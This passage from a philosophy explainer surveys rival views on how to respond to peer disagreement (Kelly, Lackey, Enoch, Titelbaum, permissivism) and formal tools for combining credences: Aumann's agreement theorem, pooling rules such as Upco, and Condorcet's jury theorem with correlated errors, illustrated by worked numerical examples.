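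In Kelly's most striking case, two peers are both wrong in the same direction. The evidence you share supports a credence of only 0.3, but you settle on 0.7 and your peer settles on 0.9. You compare notes and average your credences to get 0.8. Kelly argues that if the equal weight view is correct, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of you, although neither of you was reasonable before you met. But surely averaging two badly supported opinions doesn't make the result reasonable.

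He then considers one person alone. If the average credence of four peers, or of two, settles what is reasonable for them to believe, it is hard to see why one person's credence shouldn't settle what is reasonable for him. Any generally competent person would then be reasonable in believing whatever he happened to believe, at least until he learned that a peer disagreed.

Conciliationists can reply that a reasonable response to new information doesn't always produce a reasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Jack hears a bump in the night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder, though he owns three cats and two dogs. He searches upstairs, finds nobody, and infers that the intruder is downstairs. That inference is right given what he already believed, but the resulting belief is still irrational. Similarly, averaging might be the right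 response to a peer's credence without making the resulting credence of 0.8 reasonable.

Kelly anticipates this. In the earlier example, one of you started at 0.2, the other at 0.8, and both moved to 0.5. According to the reply, your 0.5 is reasonable because you began well, but your peer's is not. Yet you both now have exactly the same evidence and credence. Jack's case doesn't help, since anyone else with his evidence would be just as irrational to believe in the intruder.

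Conciliationists would do better to say that the original evidence still counts, but that the opinions of competent people are stronger evidence than Kelly allows. Kelly already partly agrees. He thinks that if many generally reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, they could reasonably believe its conclusion once each learned that the others had reached it too. So the disagreement is about how much two opinions should weigh against evidence that both people can inspect, and the answer presumably depends on how hard that evidence is to assess.

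The total evidence view also leads to the same conclusion as the equal weight view in several of the cases that make equal weight attractive. At the horse race, each spectator has a separate visual impression, and the two impressions together favour neither horse. Kelly adds a case in which someone calls out ten three-digit numbers and two people keep running totals in their heads. One gets 5,863 and the other 5,883. Neither remembers the individual numbers, so they have only the two totals as evidence and should give them equal weight. If they had a written list, went through it together step by step and still disagreed, Kelly thinks the one whose arithmetic was sound could be fairly confident in their answer.

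But how would she know that her arithmetic was the sound one? Kelly's answer is that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better justified in thinking she has read it correctly than someone who only seems to recognise it. Good and bad reasoning often feel the same, but nobody concludes from this that they are equally good. He makes the same point against Elga's argument about the 100 unchecked races. The total evidence view doesn't let you be 70% confident that you are right every time you disagree, because your friend will have reasoned better in some cases. It does let you stop counting someone as a peer if he reasons badly. Suppose a fellow student strikes you as sensible at the first meeting of a seminar, but over the term he defends his views with flimsy arguments and answers objections poorly, and by the end you no longer consider him a peer. Kelly thinks this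 can be perfectly reasonable if the student's arguments really were flimsy, but unreasonable if you were too dogmatic to see their merits.

This is plausible about the seminar, but the view is hard to apply without favouring yourself. Suppose two peers are each right in half of their disagreements. Both try to follow the view, and each ends up 70% confident of being the one who read the evidence correctly. Kelly can say that one of them has misapplied the view each time, but both will still be right only half the time when they are 70% confident. Either could have avoided this overconfidence by staying at 50%.

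### Very strong justification

Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* that the force of a peer's disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you had in your belief beforehand, together with what you know about your own situation. She rejects both the view that such disagreement always has force and the view that it never does. When a dinner companion denies that three and three make six, you are about as well justified as anyone can be, and you know that you aren't joking or drunk, but you can't be as sure that he isn't. This breaks the symmetry between you, so you may keep your belief and conclude that something is wrong with him.

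Christensen reaches the same verdict about the diner who checks his sum repeatedly on a calculator, but without relying on the sum. Lackey lets the strength of your justification count directly against the other person, which the independence principle forbids. According to Justin, she thinks you should weigh that strength against how sure you are that the other person is your peer, and she doubts that any more general principle exists.

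Justin objects with a case about two pilots flying to Hawaii in a small, unpressurised plane. The instrument readings support a credence of 0.99 that they have enough fuel. One pilot does the calculation correctly and becomes highly confident that they do. Her co-pilot points out that their altitude puts them at moderate risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Hypoxic pilots get such calculations right only half the time. Justin thinks Lackey's view would allow the pilot to dismiss the warning because she is so confident about the fuel.

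That seems unfair to Lackey, because the pilot lacks the personal information that the view requires. She feels clear-headed, but she would feel that way with hypoxia too. Still, the case suggests how narrow the protection is. You can usually tell whether you are drunk or joking, but you can't usually tell by introspection whether your training or politics has biased you, and those are the faults people worry about in most serious disputes.

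Besong argues that the justificationist view gives the wrong result in a variation on another old example, in which someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. In the original, Tom's mother says that he was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. Seeing someone you know gives you about as much justification as you ever get in everyday life, and knowing that you are sober doesn't help rule out a twin.

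Whether you should hold your ground may also depend on how resilient your confidence is, rather than how high it is. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, defends a moderate position on which "net resilience" determines when you should conciliate. A credence is resilient if further evidence would move it only a little. Someone who has done a sum once in his head and someone who has checked it five times on paper might both have a credence of 0.9, but the second has much more reason to expect that one contrary answer won't change it.

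### An insight you can't share

Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism. David Lewis, whom he regarded as a philosopher of formidable ability, believed the opposite. In a 1996 paper, van Inwagen guessed that he must have some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. It would have to be an insight he couldn't communicate, since he had done his best to explain it and Lewis had understood all his arguments.

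Whoever had an insight of this kind would have evidence the other lacked, so strictly speaking they wouldn't be peers in Kelly's original sense. Kelly also gives a reason not to dismiss the idea too quickly. He denies that evidence must be something you could usefully cite to your opponent. Reasonable people have blind spots, and a good argument is still good even if an able person repeatedly fails to see its force.

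But Lewis could have said the same about his own position, and van Inwagen would have had no way to show that his insight was the real one. If two people hold contradictory views and each reports an insight that the other lacks, at least one of them is mistaken, so in such disputes these reports can't be right more than half the time. The feeling of insight would help only if it had proved more reliable elsewhere, for example if a mathematician's hunches often turned out to be provable. Van Inwagen may really have had the insight, but Lewis had just as much reason to think that he was the one who had it.

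### Judging from where you stand

If your thermometer reads 68 degrees and a friend's equally reliable one reads 72, you have no reason to prefer yours just because it is yours. The equal weight view treats two people's judgments in much the same way. David Enoch argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010) that you can't treat your own judgment as just another reading, because you have to rely on your own beliefs to make any comparison.

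Justin reports that Enoch thinks a disagreement with a friend should make you less confident of the disputed claim and lower your estimate of both people's reliability, but that you may lower your estimate of hers more than your own. Enoch argues that you need evidence, usually a record, to count someone as a peer, and that you may count today's disagreement in that record as her mistake. How much your confidence should fall depends on the rest of your evidence and on what else you justifiably believe.

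Justin isn't quite right to accuse Enoch of double counting. He says a disagreement can be a reason to doubt your answer or a reason to trust your friend's judgment less, but not both. Suppose, however, that each of you is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 95% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 65% of the time. Each of you then has an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If you disagree, and your errors are unrelated, the chance that you are right falls from 80% to 50%. The same disagreement, counted only once, also lowers the chance that your friend is a good judge from 50% to about 36%, and the chance that you are by the same amount.

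But the calculation gives Enoch the lopsided result he wants only if you begin with more confidence than your record supports. If you start at 90% instead of 80%, you end up about 69% sure of your answer, and the chance that she is a good judge falls to about 27%. Enoch is willing to allow the extra confidence to avoid scepticism. Yet even if you have to rely on your own mind to reach any conclusion, you can use it to work out that you are wrong as often as she is.

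### Mistakes about rationality

Many conciliationists accept that it is irrational to hold an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it. Michael Titelbaum's 2015 defence of the right reasons view starts from this principle. Suppose a juror's situation requires her to believe that the defendant is guilty, but she comes to believe that it forbids this. If she keeps her belief in guilt, she violates the principle. If she gives it up, she fails to believe something that rationality requires. So her new belief can't be rational. Titelbaum extends the argument to other mistakes about what rationality requires, and concludes that all such mistakes are irrational. A peer's dissent therefore can't make it rational for the juror to misjudge what the evidence supports.

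A conciliationist can object that the peer's verdict becomes part of the juror's situation once she hears it, so rationality may no longer require her to believe the defendant is guilty. Titelbaum's broader conclusion is meant to answer this objection. Even after hearing the verdict, she can't rationally believe that the original evidence pointed the other way, and without that belief she seems to have no reason to change her mind.

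Titelbaum's conclusion requires a very demanding idea of rationality. Working out what a body of evidence supports can be as hard as working out a proof, yet on this view any false belief about it is irrational, however many experts endorse that belief. Kelly's mathematician would have to treat the whole profession's verdict as no reason to think that her premises fail to support the conjecture. Justin cites a 2019 paper by Claire Field as one answer. Field argues that people can be rationally mistaken about rationality, just as they can about other subjects. If Field is right, the principle about forbidden attitudes must sometimes give way. This conflict is much the same as the one Christensen accepts as a drawback of modesty.

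### Different starting points

Each defence so far has assumed that at least one person has made a mistake or missed something. Permissivists reject this assumption because they think the same body of evidence can rationally support more than one credence in a claim. The opposing view, the uniqueness thesis, holds that for any claim and any body of evidence, exactly one credence is rational.

Kelly favours permissivism, although he argues against the equal weight view without relying on it. Suppose your credence is 0.7 and your friend's is slightly lower, and each of you has recognised all along that the other figure would also be a reasonable response to the evidence. It is unclear why either of you should change your credence when you discover that you differ. Kelly thinks a defender of equal weight has to say that this case is impossible, and so is committed to uniqueness. That commitment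 is extreme, since even Bayesians who put strict limits on rational starting credences rarely think that only one set is allowed.

For a Bayesian example, suppose that before seeing the evidence, you give a hypothesis a credence of 0.5 and your friend gives it 0.1. You then both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Your odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, a credence of 0.9, and hers go from 1:9 to 1:1, a credence of 0.5. Neither of you has miscalculated, and you agree about how strong the new evidence is.

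Roger White argued for uniqueness at length in 2005 but stopped short of endorsing it. He thought that permissivism makes it pointless to weigh evidence. If the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, then instead of weighing it she could take a pill that gives her one of those beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, and reasoning would seem to offer her no better chance of the truth, yet no juror should decide a case this way.

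Permissivists can answer that the juror doesn't think the two verdicts are equally likely to be true. Given her starting assumptions, the evidence favours one of them, so she would see the pill as a bad gamble. But then she must think her starting assumptions are a better guide to the truth than the rival ones, which she has admitted are just as rational. If she has a reason to think so, she can share it with the other jurors. If not, her confidence depends on an assumption she can't defend any better than they can defend theirs.

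Justin argues on similar grounds that conciliationists don't need the uniqueness thesis as Kelly states it. The two copy-editors who counted 76 and 70 errors might both be rational if they started from different assumptions, but their counts can't both be correct. Their disagreement is therefore evidence that at least one of them is wrong, even if neither has been irrational.

So different starting points often explain a dispute without entitling either side to stand firm. The case for standing firm is strongest when the gap between them is small, as in Kelly's example, or when the other person's assumptions are so alien that nobody can compare them neutrally with yours. Everyone holds some assumptions without further reasons, and someone who waited for a neutral defence of each one would never believe anything. But a peer usually has a track record on questions whose answers you both eventually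 learned. That record is some evidence of how good her starting assumptions are, and you can consult it without first settling who is right this time.

### What to look for in a real dispute

Suppose two historians have read the same diaries, cables and minutes, but only one of them thinks Truman dropped the atomic bomb partly to intimidate the Soviet Union. On the right reasons view, and on Titelbaum's, whether she may keep her belief depends on what the documents support, so all she can do is reread them. On the total evidence view, she should also consider how clear the documents are and how many other historians have judged them independently. An explicit statement of the motive in Truman's handwriting could outweigh a good deal of dissent, but a few ambiguous remarks could not.

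Lackey's view would help her little, because no interpretation of a president's motives is as well justified as a simple sum, and her colleague is presumably as sober as she is. After years in the archives, she might feel that she understands Truman in a way she can't put into words. It would then matter whether such hunches had proved right when archives released new papers. For Enoch, it would matter how well her view fits with her other justified beliefs about the period and her colleague.

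A permissivist would ask whether the two of them disagree about the documents at all. Perhaps, before opening the first box, she already expected a wartime president to think about his postwar rivals, and her colleague didn't. If so, rereading the cables together won't settle much, and they would do better to compare how often other leaders in a similar position turned out to have such motives.

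## How should you combine other people's probabilities with your own?

The two historians might disagree because they brought different expectations to the same documents. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that ideal reasoners who start with the same expectations but see different evidence can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem doesn't specify how far each should move, so people who want a figure usually turn to a pooling rule, a formula that combines several credences into one.

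### Aumann's theorem

The theorem assumes that both people have a common prior. Before either learns anything private, they assign the same probability to every possibility, so they would still agree if they received the same information. It also assumes that their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If both assumptions hold, their credences in the claim must be equal.

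Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Aumann gives a small example, adapted here to cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Ines learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Omar learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1. Ines knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so her credence is 1/2. Omar knows only that it isn't the 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence. But Omar can't rule out that the card is a 3, in which case Ines couldn't tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Their credences are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

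When they talk, Omar announces 1/3, which reveals that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, Ines would now know that and drop her credence to zero. She says she is still at 1/2, so Omar rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's general result that people who keep announcing their credences this way reach common knowledge of a single credence after a limited number of steps.

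Aumann published the theorem somewhat hesitantly because its proof is so short. The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that Ines and Omar commonly know to contain the truth. If we divide this set according to what Ines might have learned, her credence in the claim is q1 in every part, so the claim has probability q1 across the whole set. Dividing the set according to what Omar might have learned gives the claim probability q2 by the same reasoning. Since they share a prior, q1 must equal q2.

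### Does it apply to real people?

Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that much the same result holds under far less ideal conditions. Suppose, for example, that John and Mary look out of their windows at a car speeding away. John's first impression is that it's an old tan Ford, while Mary thinks it's a newer brown Chevy. If Mary thinks John is honest and would believe what she does given the same information, she should treat his answer as a sign of something he noticed and she missed. If it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is at least as high as Mary's, the two estimates must be equal, even if John and Mary don't know each other's exact estimates.

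They also don't need to trust each other completely. If each thinks there is only a small chance that the other lied or misheard, their estimates can differ only a little. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves a similar limit on disagreement for people who know each other's credences only roughly.

Cowen and Hanson also point out that an exchange between ideal reasoners would be unpredictable. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she shouldn't be able to guess whether his next estimate will be above or below three. In practice, someone in Mary's position can usually guess that it will be above three.

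The most important assumption is the common prior, which permissivists have no reason to grant. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann admits that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, though they may also suspect each other of systematic bias. *The Complexity of Agreement* suggests that if different life experiences caused two people's priors to differ, those experiences are just more information, and the two may have shared a prior before they had them. This argument seems too quick, because an upbringing can change how someone weighs evidence without teaching them any facts.

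Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if the people in it don't meet the standards they apply to others. They use this definition to try to avoid the question of which priors are rational. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They suggest that most people have priors that favour their own reasoning, disapprove of such priors in others, and deceive themselves about having them. They tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. The survey is good evidence that many people overrate themselves, but it doesn't show who does so in a particular dispute. Someone who is the better judge will also disagree with an overconfident colleague.

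If you and a friend both know that you disagree and the disagreement persists, the theorem implies that you have different priors, or your credences aren't common knowledge, or at least one of you isn't reasoning ideally. But it applies equally to both of you, so it also can't show which of you should revise your credence.

It doesn't give a figure for the final credence either. Omar moved all the way to Ines's credence, but in another of Aumann's examples two people meet in the middle. They begin by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and the other sees tails, so their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. After they exchange these figures, both move to 1/2. If each had instead tossed the coin four times, one seeing three heads and the other three tails, their credences would again be 2/3 and 1/3. If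 neither knows how many tosses the other has made, each may reasonably give more weight to their own credence.

### Three pooling rules

In principle, you can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move your own credence. You treat a friend's credence as evidence and ask how much more likely she would be to report it if the claim were true than if it were false. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept this standard but doubt that people can often meet it. For example, if you have just met a professor from Helsinki, you probably have no prior opinion about how likely she was to give a credence of 0.4. In such cases, you can use a pooling rule as a shortcut.

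Suppose your credence in a claim is p = 0.8 and your friend's is q = 0.4. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

(p + q)/2 = (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.60

Another rule uses odds, which are a credence divided by one minus that credence. Your odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and your friend's are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product:

√[p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)] = √(4 × 0.67) ≈ 1.63

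Odds of 1.63 correspond to a credence of 1.63/2.63, or about 0.62.

Easwaran and colleagues defend a third rule, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others":

pq/[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 0.73

In terms of odds, Upco multiplies yours by your friend's without taking the square root, which gives about 2.67.

The two means are close here, but they can be far apart for unlikely events. If one person gives a disaster a credence of 0.5 and another 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.25 and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.03. Upco gives 0.001, because it treats a credence of 0.5 as no evidence. Pooled estimates of the risk from AI can depend heavily on which mean is used.

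All three rules give the same answer if you and your friend swap credences. Easwaran and colleagues consider this the essence of the equal weight view, so on their account the view doesn't require the arithmetic mean. They think philosophers have overlooked the other rules because so many of their examples use exactly opposite credences, such as 0.8 and 0.2, for which all three rules give 0.5.

### Deriving Upco from Bayes' rule

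Let A be the disputed claim. When you learn that your friend's credence in A is q, Bayes' rule multiplies your odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = p/(1 − p) × P(she reports q | A)/P(she reports q | not A)

Suppose she rounds her credence to the nearest tenth, and you think the chance of her reporting a given figure is proportional to that figure if A is true and to one minus that figure if A is false. The chance that she reports 0.4 is then 4/55 if A is true and 6/55 if it is false. (Dividing by 55 makes the chances of the eleven possible reports sum to one.) The likelihood ratio is 4/6, which is q/(1 − q) for q = 0.4, and multiplying it by your odds gives your new odds under Upco.

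Upco follows even if you don't believe in those exact chances, as long as the ratio for each possible report q is q/(1 − q). For example, you might expect her to be cautious and nearly always say something close to 0.5.

But this ratio is reasonable only if her evidence is separate from yours. Once you suppose that A is true, or that it is false, your evidence must not make her report any more or less likely. The ratio also makes 0.5 the neutral starting point, and this is often wrong. Easwaran and colleagues imagine friends in Southern California planning a day at the beach. They all know that 80% of days there are sunny, so when one of them gives Saturday a credence of 0.8, the others learn nothing new. The remedy is to divide by the odds of the shared starting point:

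new odds = your odds × her odds/starting odds

If you and your friend are both at 0.8, this gives odds of 4 × 4/4 = 4, so you both stay at 0.8. If separate forecasts had brought you both to 0.9, it would give odds of 9 × 9/4, or a probability of about 0.95.

Upco can also go wrong if you apply it to the wrong question. Suppose you and a peer draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest land heads two times in three. You have separate evidence about the mix, and each of you has a credence of 0.6 that the coin will land heads when someone tosses it tomorrow. Upco gives 0.69, which is absurd, since you both know that the chance can't exceed 2/3. What you have separate evidence about is whether the coin is biased. Each of you must have a credence of 0.6 in that too, and Upco raises it to 0.69, which makes your credence in heads about 0.62. (Easwaran and colleagues print 0.63,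 apparently a slip.)

### When agreement should raise your confidence

If your credence is 0.8 and your friend's is 0.7, either mean brings you down to about 0.75. Upco gives 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. This is higher than either of you began with, an effect Easwaran and colleagues call synergy.

Upco can make you more confident than either you or your peer was at first. This is often correct, though it may look like a flaw. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident of the right dose of a drug and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately. She is 96% confident of the same dose. It would be strange for him to become less confident because her figure was slightly lower than his. Upco raises his confidence to 99.9%, since it is very unlikely that both doctors have made such a bad mistake.

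Synergy is right whenever your friend would be more likely to give her report if the claim were true than if it were false, given everything you already know. That depends on where her opinion came from. If you both said 0.8 because you had read the same forecast, you learn little from her report. If you watched the same horse race from different seats and both put the probability that Horse A won at 0.8, you should both become more confident.

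People who share all their evidence can still make separate mistakes. The two diners see the same bill, which settles what they owe, so they can only go wrong in the arithmetic. If both had got $43 with a credence of 0.9, Upco would raise their credence to about 0.99. Easwaran and colleagues think this is right, as long as one diner's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely.

Meteorologists are in a different position, because even a perfect reading of their data would leave the weather uncertain. Suppose two of them each give rain a credence of 0.55. Each thinks that the data support either 0.6 or 0.4, and is 75% confident that the correct figure is 0.6. Their agreement makes them 90% confident that it is 0.6, so their credence in rain rises to 0.58. Their credence shouldn't go above 0.6, however many colleagues agree with them.

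Upco exaggerates synergy when people haven't formed their opinions independently. Suppose your credence is 0.8 and two other people are each at 0.6. Combining all three credences takes you to 0.90. But if the other two have already used Upco to combine their credences with each other, they will each report 0.69, and you will end up at 0.95 because you have counted both of their original opinions twice. How much weight you should give to agreement among many people therefore depends largely on how independently they formed their opinions.

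### Objections to averaging

If you average with one person at a time, the result depends on the order in which you meet them. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone with a probability of 0.3 who meets a peer at 0.5 and then another at 0.8, and ends up at 0.6. She would have ended up at 0.525 if she had met them in the opposite order, and at 0.533 if she had met them together. She could avoid this by keeping a tally of everyone who has contributed to each of her opinions and averaging afresh each time, but few people could do that. Taking geometric means one person at a time causes the same problem. Upco gives 0.63 in any order, because it multiplies the probabilities and the order of multiplication makes no difference.

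Writers on Bayesian updating had long known of another order effect that arises when peers also receive ordinary evidence. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, gives an example in which two peers know that a coin is either fair or rigged to always land heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it is rigged, and the other has 0.2. If they average first, they are both at 0.5, and seeing the coin land heads raises this to 0.667. If they see it land heads first, their credences become 0.889 and 0.333, which average to 0.611. Wilson adds that if they learned of their disagreement and saw the toss at the same moment, the equal weight view would not determine their final credences, since nothing would settle which step to take first.

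The difference comes from keeping the weights equal after the toss. Before the toss, the first person gave heads a chance of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.6, so the result is some evidence that the first is the better guide to this coin. If they now weight their credences 3 to 2 in the first person's favour, the average is 0.667, just as when they compared first. A conciliationist can accept this correction, but then peers who start with equal weights should give them up as soon as one predicts something better than the other.

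The geometric mean of odds gives 0.667 without any correction, whether the two people compare probabilities before or after seeing the toss. Upco gives 0.667 if they compare first but 0.80 if they see the toss first, because it then counts the toss twice. Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that Upco overcounts shared evidence, and they would divide out the evidence both people have used.

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, tried to state equal weight as an exact Bayesian rule. They required, among other things, that it shouldn't matter whether you learn a fact before or after consulting a peer. They also considered a more controversial requirement, that consulting a peer shouldn't reverse a judgment you both already share about how one claim bears on another. The arithmetic mean can fail both. To put one of their numerical examples into words, suppose two people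 are wondering whether a minister will resign and whether the government will fall. Both think that a resignation would make the fall slightly less likely:

| | Credence in resignation | Credence in fall | Credence in fall, given resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Second person | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Both, after averaging | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

After averaging, both think a resignation would make the fall more likely. If they had learned of the resignation first and then averaged, they would have ended up at 0.51 instead of 0.59.

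Jehle and Fitelson then looked for rules that come close to the average without breaking the laws of probability or depending on order. In this example, such a rule must be allowed to miss the average by more than 1/16 on some claim, and in other examples by more than 0.1. It also can't always both bring the two people into agreement and move them the same distance. "Equal weight" could reasonably mean either of these, so its defenders have to choose between them.

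Averaging can also create a connection between events that both people think are unrelated. Suppose you give each of two coins a 1/3 chance of landing heads, a peer gives each 2/3, and you both think the tosses are unrelated. If you average your credences in the four possible results, two heads gets 5/18 and heads then tails gets 4/18. After seeing the first coin land heads, you would then have to raise your credence that the second will land heads from 1/2 to 5/9. Upco gives each of the four results 1/4, so the tosses remain unrelated. The philosopher Carl Wagner has replied that in such cases you should obviously average the chances for each coin first and then work out the combinations. Easwaran and colleagues answer that the averaging formula doesn't specify when to do that.

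Whether this is a fault depends on why you are averaging. Suppose you think either you or your peer is exactly right about both coins, and you can't tell which. Then seeing the first coin land heads should make you trust your peer more, because she expected heads, and 5/9 is the correct credence for the second. The reversal over the minister has a similar explanation. The second person was much more confident of both the resignation and the fall, so a resignation would suggest that he is the better judge. The arithmetic mean is a sensible rule when you think one of you has read the evidence correctly. If you think you are both partly right, it treats the two events as connected when neither of you has any reason to think they are.

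### Adding another person's evidence to your own

*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) builds on a result by Franz Dietrich. When opinions concern objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, Upco has the same effect as adding the other person's evidence to your own.

In Aumann's coin example, suppose one person has privately seen three heads and a tail, and the other a single tail. Their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, which Upco combines into 1/2. But someone who had seen all five tosses would have a credence of 4/7. Now suppose the two people instead report their credence in each possible value of x, the coin's chance of landing heads. The first person's credences are proportional to x³(1 − x), with one factor for each toss, and the second's to 1 − x. Multiplying them gives x³(1 − x)², which matches the credences of someone who had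 seen all five tosses and so gives 4/7 for heads on the next toss. These fuller reports include how much evidence each person has, which the figures 2/3 and 1/3 leave out.

Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts. In the coin example, an onlooker who has seen no tosses and treats every bias as equally likely could multiply the two reports and reach 4/7, without hearing anything about the tosses. But if both people had seen the same tail, the onlooker would count it twice and get 4/7 instead of the correct 2/3. Experts in one field have usually read many of the same studies, so the method is most useful when the experts have collected their own data. It also needs a credence for every possible value of whatever they are studying, which few experts publish.

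### Choosing a rule

No single rule works for every pair of experts. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson considers three cases in which someone would defer to either of two experts, and finds that the right way to combine the experts' probabilities depends on how that person thinks the experts are related.

If you think one person is more skilled than the other, you can give her credence more weight in an arithmetic mean, or raise her odds to a power in the other two rules. In Upco, a power of 2 counts her as two separate people, and using a power of 1/2 for both of you gives the geometric mean of odds. Powers above 1 can have the strange result that you trust her evidence more than she does. For example, if you are at 0.5 and she is at 0.8, a power of 2 takes you to 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues don't know whether there is a way to avoid this.

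If someone has seen all your evidence and more, and handles evidence at least as well as you do, you should adopt her credence. But with two such experts, your credence can end up more extreme than either of theirs. Suppose all three of you start at 0.7, and the experts investigate separately and each arrive at 0.8. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the odds you all started with gives you 0.87, because each expert has found evidence that the other hasn't.

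The last column of this table applies each rule to the original pair, with you at 0.8 and your friend at 0.4.

| Situation | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, and one of you has probably read it correctly | Arithmetic mean, with the weights adjusted as predictions succeed or fail | 0.60 |
| Same evidence, and each of you may be partly right | Geometric mean of odds | 0.62 |
| Separate evidence, and both of you started at 0.5 | Upco | 0.73 |
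| Separate evidence, and both of you started at 0.6 | Upco, divided by the starting odds | 0.64 |
| Same evidence, but she is more skilled | Geometric mean of odds, here with twice as much weight on hers | 0.55 |
| She has all your evidence and more, and is at least as skilled | Adopt her credence | 0.40 |

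## How much should it count that many people agree?

If one colleague independently reaches the same opinion as you, you have reason to become more confident. If another ninety-nine people share it, you may have overwhelming reason to become more confident still, or almost none, depending on how they came to agree. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the most favourable case in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

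Suppose an odd number of judges, to avoid ties, vote on a question that has two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet's theorem applies if every judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and one judge's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The chance that the majority is right then grows with the number of judges and approaches 1.

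If judges are each right 60% of the time, and their votes behave like tosses of a biased coin, the majority of three judges is right about 65% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority of 11 judges is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. With 101 judges, the share of correct votes typically lands within five percentage points of 60%, so it seldom drops below half.

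If each judge were right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 judges would be right 2% of the time. Adding less able people can also make the majority less reliable. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than on a panel with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the panel's majority is right only 79% of the time.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Real judges almost never meet the condition that their errors be unrelated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, their errors can be related even when a secret ballot stops one person's vote from influencing another's, because the judges have heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods and perhaps sat in the same hot courtroom. Even doctors who run separate tests on a patient may all go wrong because of something in that patient's physiology.

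In the worst case, all 101 judges believe the same witness, who is right 60% of the time. The majority is then also right 60% of the time, so asking all of them is no more reliable than asking one.

A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading in one trial out of four. Each judge is right 30% of the time in those trials and 70% of the time in the others. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of three does almost as well as before, at 64%. But a majority of 101 gets nearly all the misleading trials wrong and nearly all the others right, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%, and increasing the number of judges to a million would not improve that.

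Applying the theorem to each kind of trial separately doesn't solve the problem. The judges' errors are unrelated once you know whether the evidence is misleading, but in the misleading trials each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's other condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem, which requires only that judges face favourable circumstances at least as often as equally unfavourable ones. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but they remain fallible however large they get, because they can't do better than the evidence they share.

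### How many opinions is a crowd worth?

When people estimate a quantity, one can say roughly how much a shared error reduces the accuracy of their average. Gregory Lewis (not the David Lewis who disagreed with van Inwagen about free will) uses the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. If the guesses scatter around the true number and their errors are unrelated, the average of 10 guesses has about a third of the error of a typical guess, and the average of 100 has about a tenth.

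Now let r be the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each guess has variance σ², the average of n guesses has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m unrelated guesses has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts with r = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3 independent experts. Ten experts with the same r would count for almost as much.

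| Average correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of experts never exceeds 1/r, however many you add. Surveying 1,000 specialists instead of 100 may give you a much more precise estimate of what specialists in the field believe, but hardly any more evidence about whether they are right.

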